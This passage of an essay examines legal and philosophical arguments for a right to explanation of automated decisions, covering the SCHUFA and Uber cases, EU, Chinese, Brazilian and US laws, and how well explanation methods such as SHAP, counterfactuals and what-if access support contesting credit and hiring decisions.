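Hubrig objects that this turns a right to control one's own data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards, and that people should be able to question a system before it shuts them out. The objection has some force, since a tenant may lose a flat in a day and wait months for an explanation. But the relevant wording of the GDPR concerns automated decisions, and a score that nobody has used has not yet led to a decision. People can also ask for a copy of their stored data without having been refused anything. That is often enough to find a wrong entry,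 but not to find a bad rule, such as one that gives too much weight to moving house.

The dispute concerned SCHUFA's older scoring model. In spring 2026 the company began introducing a score with twelve published criteria, and a new German law on scoring took effect on 20 November. The rulings on proof and trade secrets could still matter for the new score and for other companies whose scores determine who gets a contract.

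### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for Uber. It was the second-largest penalty under European privacy law, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and it could permanently close a driver's account if their ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out of their accounts.

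The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the two violations the authority found: Uber had made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and it had not told drivers enough about them. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

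A perfect explanation would therefore have dealt with only one of the violations. A driver told exactly which rating triggered the suspension would still have had no human to consider whether the rating was fair. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, so no court has yet made a final decision. The fine is large enough to get other companies' attention, but it came at least four years after the events and does not compensate the drivers for lost income.

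### Newer duties to explain

Several newer laws refer directly to explanations. The table compares them with the older ones:

| Law | Who must explain | What they must explain | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | The lender | The specific principal reasons for a refusal | In the notice, or when the applicant asks |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation that made the automated decision, including a credit bureau if its score was decisive | The procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data | On request, normally within a month |
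| EU consumer credit directive, Article 18 | The lender | The logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision | On request |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | After a decision that the person believes has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | The organisation that made the automated decision | The decision | On request, if it has a major effect on the person's rights |
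| Brazil's General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | The organisation that made the automated decision | The criteria and procedures it used, apart from trade secrets | On request |

The consumer credit directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers assessments that merely involve automated processing, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. Consumers can give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment. The directive does not cover mortgages, which have their own rules, or most loans above €100,000.

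Because the directive places the duty to explain on the lender, it could bring back the problem in the first SCHUFA case. A bank that bought a score may be unable to explain how the credit bureau calculated it. The applicant would then have to ask the bank about its part in the decision and separately use the GDPR to ask the bureau about the score.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists high-risk uses in an annex, including hiring, education, access to essential services and law enforcement. Article 86, quoted in full in Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on such systems. Górski argues that Article 86 will not cover consumer credit, because it does not apply where another EU law already provides the right, as the credit directive does. It could matter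 more to rejected job applicants. If an employer uses a model to rank candidates and a manager makes the final choice, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, but Article 86 could.

It is unclear when this right begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. This postponed the main rules for systems listed in the annex to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

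Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the amended Article 113 also postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A rejected job applicant could argue that the right to an explanation already exists because the annex lists hiring systems. The employer could reply that no system in the annex is legally high-risk until December 2027. Until a court settles this, the right is safe to rely on only from that date.

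China's law also gives people the right to refuse decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have a major effect on their rights. Brazil treats trade secrets differently from the EU. A Brazilian company may withhold information to protect them, but the data protection authority can then audit the system for discrimination. Like ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS scores, such an audit could reveal unequal treatment of a group but not a mistake in one applicant's file. In 2019, Brazil also dropped a requirement that a human carry out any review of an automated decision.

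US states have begun to add rules that go beyond credit. Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024. As first written, it required organisations to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how far an AI system had contributed, and what kinds of data it had used. Legislators delayed the law, and a later act, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from the same day. The UK, by contrast, has relaxed its rules. Since February 2026 it has generally permitted significant automated decisions if organisations provide safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

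### How well explanation methods meet these duties

None of these laws requires an organisation to use SHAP, LIME or any other particular method, so engineers have to work out which methods would produce an explanation that a court might accept.

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to make it easier to check whether explanation methods meet the Act's requirements. For each explanation duty in the Act, a legal expert on the team recorded whom it addresses, what needs explaining, and whether the explanation comes before or after the system's output. The researchers then decided which properties each duty makes mandatory or desirable. For example, an explanation might need to be faithful, or to stay much the same when the input changes slightly.

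Under the Act, the company that develops a high-risk system must document its design and logic. It must also provide instructions on interpreting the output and overseeing the system to the organisation that will use it. That organisation, in turn, must give the people affected an explanation. Global methods such as partial dependence plots are mainly useful for the documentation.

Sovrano and colleagues scored ten post-hoc methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. These are some of the scores:

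| Method | Names only factors that mattered | Covers all the factors that mattered | Stable when inputs change slightly | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| DiCE, which finds several counterfactuals | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Partial dependence plot | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Decision tree that imitates a black box | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

No method does well on everything. Counterfactuals may give two almost identical applicants quite different advice. Both pieces of advice could be correct, but an applicant who compared them might reasonably suspect unfair treatment. LIME scores low for stability because it uses random variants.

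These scores are judgements based on published research, not measurements on a real system. The team asked ChatGPT-4o for initial estimates and then revised all of them. A score is meaningful only relative to those of the other nine methods, so SHAP's two 5s for faithfulness do not show that its explanations are always correct. A lender could still be wrong to conclude from SHAP values that earning more would help an applicant, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved. The scoring team cautions that a high overall score does not prove legal compliance.

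The comparison also leaves out readable models used directly to make decisions. A lender that uses a scorecard can calculate exactly the principal reasons Regulation B requires, so it does not have to defend an approximation. This gives Rudin's approach a legal advantage, separate from any argument about accuracy.

In 2024, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and colleagues looked beyond the AI Act to European data protection law, product liability law and the duties of company directors. They found that each area requires explanations with different properties. Existing methods did not fully meet any of these requirements, and were particularly weak on correctness and on indicating how much confidence to place in an explanation.

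An explanation can serve one legal purpose and fail another. In an example from Górski, a 55-year-old learns that the lender would have approved an applicant aged 50 or younger. Nobody can become younger, so the explanation is useless for recourse, but it could be valuable evidence in a discrimination claim. The credit directive also requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate financial information, so an explanation showing that a lender used someone's social contacts might expose a breach.

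Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure. To give one, an employer would need to know who saw the model's ranking, whether they looked at other evidence, and how often they disagreed with the ranking. These facts cannot be calculated from the model, and an organisation that did not record them at the time may be unable to reconstruct them. Górski argues that the law should be read as requiring a legal justification too.

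### Whether the explanations help

Courts can rule that a person was entitled to an explanation, but they do not follow up to see what the person did with it. The judgment in the Austrian case does not show whether a better explanation would have got the customer a phone contract. The people in these cases are also not representative of everyone affected. The 171 French drivers had the support of a human rights organisation, and most people who lose access to an account never bring a complaint.

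The FCA's credit experiment gives reason to doubt that a legally better explanation always helps more. The exact decision rule is much closer than a bare list of the available data to what the Court asked for in the Austrian case. Yet participants who saw the rule were less likely to challenge refusals based on flawed logic.

Regulators could use the notices that lenders already send to test which explanations help refused applicants. They could randomly assign applicants to receive different lawful explanations, such as two principal reasons or a counterfactual, and then count how many in each group found a real error, appealed successfully or qualified for credit a year later. US lenders have sent refusal notices for about fifty years, so the main cost would be following up with the applicants.

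## Why explanations may be owed to the people decided about

Lawmakers can repeal a right to an explanation, and philosophers ask whether people would still be entitled to one if no law required it. One claim in their debate is that explaining is a social act, which works only if it suits the listener and the question. A separate claim, easily confused with the first, is that society should require explanations from those who use machines to make decisions about people. There is good evidence about how people explain things to each other, but it does not show that anyone owes an explanation.

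### Explaining as a social act

In 1990 the psychologist Denis Hilton described explanation as a kind of conversation. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), Hilton held that a good explanation has to be relevant to the focus of the question. Miller (2017) reviewed this and other social science research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, and thought most AI researchers did not know about it.

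One of Miller's main findings is that people ask for explanations with an alternative in mind. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the general form as "Why P rather than Q?" A refused loan applicant might mean "Why did you refuse me when you approved me last year?" or "Why did you refuse me instead of offering a smaller loan?" The lender could answer the question about last year by saying that the applicant's debts have grown, without listing everything else the model considered. That answer would not help someone who wanted to know about a smaller loan.

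Miller also found that people expect a few selected causes rather than a complete list, and that statistics alone do not satisfy them. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) describes Miller's distinction between finding the causes of an event, which one person can do alone, and passing that knowledge on, which takes at least two people. In 2021 Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues went further, calling explanation a social practice that both people build together. The person explaining watches for signs of confusion and adjusts, which a list of SHAP values cannot do, so someone still has to talk to the applicant.

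This research describes how people explain things, but not when they have a duty to. A chef who explains a sauce has to suit the explanation to the customer, but may also keep the recipe secret. To conclude that a lender must explain its refusals, we need a moral premise about what people are entitled to.

In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) describe the right to explanation as first of all a moral right, because people deserve explanations when choices significantly affect them and they do not understand those choices. As it stands, this premise is too broad. Someone whose marriage proposal is turned down may be devastated and not understand why, but cannot demand a full account of the reasons. The more careful arguments therefore depend on something particular to institutions.

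### Planning and speaking for oneself

In 2009, Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools and introduced IMPACT, a model that scored teachers and helped officials decide whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares their situation to that of Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* who never learns what crime he is supposed to have committed. Vredenburgh's argument runs as follows:

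1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning around them, and challenging mistakes and unfair treatment.
2. This interest is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid.
3. Secret or incomprehensible rules threaten it.
4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
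5. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The kind of explanation people need depends on what they need it for. To challenge a decision or comment on a proposed rule, they need a justification, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what generally causes the outcome the institution wants. If the institution is a lender, they need to know what helps people repay loans. A counterfactual explanation does not provide this, because an applicant who acts on it might raise a number the model uses without becoming any more likely to repay.

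The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because evidence of wrongdoing might protect people just as well as an explanation. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. If the employers had had to explain why they thought the test was relevant to the job, applicants without a lawyer in the family would have had something to dispute. But the case is also a good argument for free legal help, or for auditors who check such tests before anyone applies.

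The premise about cost faces a difficulty because a detailed explanation may be too complicated for most people to use, a simple one may leave out what mattered, and giving everyone a personal one may cost too much. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and that experts help people for free.

Disclosing the general rule would have worked well for an Australian scheme that looked for overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. She earned 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000 that year, so the scheme treated her as earning A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. It could then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to. Anyone who knew the rule could see the mistake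 without an explanation of her debt. In 2019 the government conceded in court that such an average was not enough to establish a debt.

People had written that rule, so the government could simply have published it. For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests describing a simpler model that gives similar answers. This fits badly with Vredenburgh's view that false explanations are useless or harmful, because a simpler model will sometimes disagree with the network, as TREPAN's tree did. An institution that wants to use a black box may therefore find this right harder to satisfy than Vredenburgh expects.

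John Zerilli and colleagues raised a different objection in 2019, that people hold machines to a higher standard than humans. A manager who turns down a job applicant cannot describe what happened in their brain and may be mistaken about their motives. Juries in many countries give no reasons at all. Zerilli and colleagues thought it reasonable to ask a machine for the kind of reasons people give each other, but not for more.

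Vredenburgh's argument largely avoids the double-standard objection, since it applies equally to a bureaucracy run by humans and requires only that rules and reasons be given. If the public accepts less from human officials, that may be a reason to demand more from those officials. There is also a case for being stricter with software. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. No single judge has that much influence. The objection is much stronger against anyone who thinks a lender must account for every calculation in its model.

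Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. Huang and Grote reply that the alternatives offered by critics of the right, such as having independent bodies certify that models are safe, leave individuals with no part in defending themselves. That is a loss, though someone wrongly refused a loan may care more about getting the money than about arguing for it personally.

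### Justifying power to the public

Other philosophers think explanations are owed mainly to the public. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018) starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about what counts as good evidence and fair treatment. Political philosophers have long faced the same problem with laws, and one of their answers is public reason, the idea that those in power should justify rules by principles everyone can share and not by beliefs some citizens could reasonably reject. On this view, a court could not defend COMPAS just by saying it predicts arrests accurately. The court would also have to answer citizens who reasonably doubt that arrests are a fair measure of crime.

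Lazar's argument is about power:

1. Some people use computer systems to govern others, meaning that they set, apply and enforce the rules of an institution.
2. Such power is acceptable only if they follow proper procedures and have the right to use it.
3. Both conditions require that the community that authorises the power can check whether they are met.
4. The community cannot check this without explanations.
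5. Those who govern with computer systems must therefore be able to explain their decisions to the community.

Lazar argues that good results are not enough. In Lazar's example, a town uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen, and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some litter. The computer may have chosen this person, but you have no way to find out. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority over you.

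The example supports the third premise better than the fourth. An official badge would solve the constable's problem without anyone needing to know how the computer made its choice. Explanations become necessary when the public has to judge the procedure itself. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar's view that institutions must then disclose their rules and show that the training data was suitable evidence, that the process is robust, and that it can reach the right decisions for the right reasons. A feature attribution provides very little of this information.

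On Lazar's account, institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. An institution does not have to explain every decision, provided it could do so if asked, and the explanation only has to be clear to a reasonably competent citizen. This account fits the Dutch childcare benefits affair well, because Parliament needed to know that the tax authority's model used citizenship and why officials thought that was acceptable. Thousands of letters to individual parents might never have revealed this.

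The argument is weaker support for giving a refused loan applicant a personal explanation. It is also unclear how many private companies govern in Lazar's sense. A small bank probably does not, because its customers can go elsewhere. A credit bureau whose score most lenders use comes much closer to governing.

### Answering for a decision

Like the MYCIN researchers, Kevin Baum and colleagues argued in 2022 that people who remain responsible for acting on a machine's advice need to understand it. A doctor who must be able to answer for a treatment, and cannot do so without reasons, needs reasons from the system. Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score to a judge who consults an expert witness. The judge may nearly always follow the expert, but cannot justify a judgment by writing only that the expert has decided.

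This argument is about what professionals need. The people decided about benefit indirectly, if the professional uses the explanation to catch a mistake or passes it on to them.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London challenged the idea that professionals need such reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked. They could still answer for their prescriptions because they had seen the results. He also noted that plausible theories about the causes of disease have often misled doctors. He therefore wanted developers to test carefully how accurate a system is for a specific use, which he considered more important than being able to explain it.

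London is right about systems whose results people can count, such as breast screening software and driverless cars. A radiologist can defend following a program's advice by citing a good trial. The loan officer has no such trial to cite, because nobody finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid. Test accuracy was also misleading for the pneumonia models, which would have sent asthmatic patients home.

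Even a properly tested model is wrong about some people, and an explanation may help to identify them. Huang and Grote imagine a model that is 95% accurate and predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he were not vegan. This is generally sensible, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. The explanation therefore gives him good reason to think he is among the 5% whom the model gets wrong, which he could not have inferred from its overall accuracy.

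Yaojun needs to know a lot about iron and anaemia to work this out. A doctor would be more likely to work it out, although the hospital clinicians who received biased advice about X-rays mostly missed such clues. So answering for some decisions may require an explanation, but the explanation may not be enough to make the answer a good one.

### Proving that a decision was wrong

The argument from contestability is that institutions make mistakes, and people should be able to get mistakes about them corrected. They cannot do this without information that only the institution has, so the institution owes them that information. The argument does not show that the information has to be an explanation of the model.

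Someone refused a loan may seek recourse by trying to become a person who would repay it, or contest the refusal because they think they would have repaid it all along. In May 2026 Freiesleben and colleagues published theorems about what someone contesting a decision can prove, using the bank's own approval threshold as the standard.

Their first theorem concerns counterfactual explanations. They trained a decision tree on real German credit records, and it refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Two such similar requests should surely get the same answer, so the tree must be wrong about one. Either decision could be the mistake, though the applicant will naturally assume it is the refusal.

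A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this can happen. Suppose that a single financial score equals a person's true probability of repaying, and that τ is 0.5. The bank's model is flawed and doubles every score below 0.5:

| | Applicant | Similar person |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of repayment | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Bank's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Bank's decision | Refuse | Approve |
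| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse |

The counterfactual "you would have been approved with a score of 0.26" is true and exposes an error, but the error is in the other person's favour, and refusing the applicant is correct.

LIME can establish even less, because it can reveal faulty estimates without finding a wrong decision. In the same example, the model's estimate for scores above 0.5 is 2 minus twice the score, so it falls as people become more reliable. LIME would reveal this pattern to someone with a score of 0.6. The bank's estimate for that person is 0.8, which is too high, but both figures are above the threshold, so the person rightly gets the loan. Everyone with a similar score also gets the right decision.

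A third method, called Anchors, looks for a few facts that are enough to determine the model's decision in nearly all similar cases. It might report that the model refuses people like the applicant whenever they have little in their current account and want more than 31 months to repay. The applicant may know of a sound reason to approve some of those people. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this again proves only that the model is wrong about some similar case. In their counterexample, however, the sound reason does not apply to the individual in question. If an applicant had a reason that was sufficient for approval, the refusal would be wrong whatever the anchor showed. But it is hard to prove that a reason is sufficient, and an explanation of the model cannot prove it.

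### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Wrong records give people a much stronger case. Take the loan applicant whose recorded income was £22,000 and who would have been approved with £34,000. Suppose the bank's records leave out a second job that pays £12,000. The applicant would need three things:

1. a copy of the facts the bank used, which would reveal the missing job;
2. payslips to prove the true income; and
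3. "what-if" access, meaning the chance to enter different facts into the model and see the result.

The applicant enters £34,000 and the model approves the loan. The theorem assumes that the model makes the correct decision when it has the correct facts, so the refusal must have been wrong. That assumption is strong, but the bank would find it hard to deny without admitting that it relies on a model it does not trust. The applicant can make this argument without understanding how the model works or showing that it is fair.

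What-if access gives the same kind of information as a counterfactual explanation, but the applicant chooses which facts to change and can prove that the new ones are true. Glenn Rodríguez needed this access because his COMPAS questionnaire contained a mistake.

A decision may also be open to challenge because equally good models disagree about it. Engineers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose a bank trains 100 models in the same way, with similar accuracy, and 70 of them would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve. Either the 70 are wrong or the 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person:

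probability of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The 30% figure shows that the outcome depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a human to look at the case. It is not the probability that this applicant's refusal was a mistake, because it applies to a model picked before anyone knows its answer. If refusal is correct, all 70 refusals are correct.

Finally, a person can offer relevant evidence that the model never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues present a proof that decisions based on more evidence contain no more errors on average, if the models are as good as they can be. The proof works when the decision threshold, τ, is 0.5, but not at every threshold. Suppose a bank lends only when the probability of repayment is above 0.8, and 1,000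 applicants all appear to have a probability of 0.85. The bank approves everyone, and 150 fail to repay. New evidence then shows that half of them have a probability of 0.95 and half 0.75. The bank now refuses the second group, which includes 375 people who would have repaid, and 25 of those it approves fail to repay, so the number of errors rises from 150 to 400.

The bank is still better off by its own standards. A threshold of 0.8 implies that the bank considers an unpaid loan four times as bad as a wrong refusal. With that weighting, the total harm falls from 600 units to 475. Institutions should still consider all the evidence, but people who are wrongly refused cannot assume that this will always help them.

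These proposals would burden a bank, which would have to train extra models, pay staff to read new evidence, and risk revealing how its model works. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that a right to contest decisions is meaningless without such information, and that an institution that cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They take the institution's own policy for granted, so if the policy is unfair, a person may have to argue against it on moral or legal grounds even when the bank has applied it perfectly.

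### Enough to trigger a review

In August 2026, Huang and Grote proposed a lower standard, under which information is good enough if it shows a possibility of error serious enough that the institution should review the decision. The applicant who could have had 1,382 marks but not 1,344 would have a reasonable claim to a review, even without proof that the refusal was the mistake. This is closer to how appeals usually work, since people rarely have to prove their case to get a review.

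Huang and Grote still doubt that a single counterfactual will be much use. They give the example of Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank happened to tell her what ratio she needed, she would see that hers was already low enough and discover the mistake. If it told her instead that a larger deposit would have been enough, she would learn nothing about the mistake. Showing her the bank's record and asking if it was correct would be simpler and more reliable.

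Discrimination can be hard to find because it may depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. She would have to test both changes together to discover this. If each of k characteristics has one alternative, there are 2ᵏ − 1 ways to change at least one of them, or 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

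Since an employer could also disclose only harmless counterfactuals, Huang and Grote want to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The number is limited because someone with unlimited access could copy the model or extract private information from it. They also suggest providing case workers who know the law and the system, since people may not know what to ask. A patient with an unexplained headache may not realise which of their habits matters until a doctor asks, and Behm might never have thought to ask about the personality test.

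In 2017 the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned that a right to an explanation was probably the wrong remedy, because it places the burden on individuals, who often lack the time and expertise to use it, and because an explanation does not by itself repair any harm. They saw more promise in certification and in other parts of European data protection law, such as requirements to assess a system's risks in advance.

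Case workers would relieve some of this burden, but they cost money, and people would still have to come forward. Edwards and Veale's approach is better for a fault that affects thousands of people, such as the averaging of incomes in Australia. It is much less likely to catch the outdated figure in Aisha's file, because inspecting the model would not reveal it.

### A justification in place of a technical account

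Górski objects that explainable AI mostly describes how a system reached its decision, when it should justify the decision. Philosophers of science draw a similar distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. People expect a judge to state the facts and the relevant law and show how the decision follows from them, not to describe which neurons fired during the trial. Górski thinks lenders owe their customers a similar justification, and calls systems that could provide it "justifiable AI".

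A justification of this kind would set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument that the customer and a regulator can both check. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a way to represent such arguments in software. Two rules support opposite outcomes, and a third rule sets which takes priority. A lender might have one rule for refusing people with large debts, another for approving people who have never missed a payment, and a third that gives the debt rule priority. An applicant could then dispute the facts, either rule, or the priority.

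This is much closer than a feature attribution to what the refused applicant needed, a reason for ignoring their £180,000 income. It also largely answers the double-standard objection, because it holds machines to the standard that courts already apply to judges.

The danger is that an institution can write a good justification for a decision it made on other grounds. A judge can do this too, but a higher court can overturn the judgment if the published reasons are bad. A lender's model will treat the next applicant the same way whatever justification the lender writes. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, but acknowledges that they sometimes present false information as fact. Górski's proposed safeguard is a set of logical rules that express expert knowledge of how the credit system works.

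The lender would still have to check each justification against the model that made the decision. A letter to the applicant who earned £22,000 might say that the bank refused the loan because of a debt of £9,000, and that it has a duty not to lend to people who are overstretched. The facts would be correct and the principle reasonable, but the model would have refused the same applicant with no debt.
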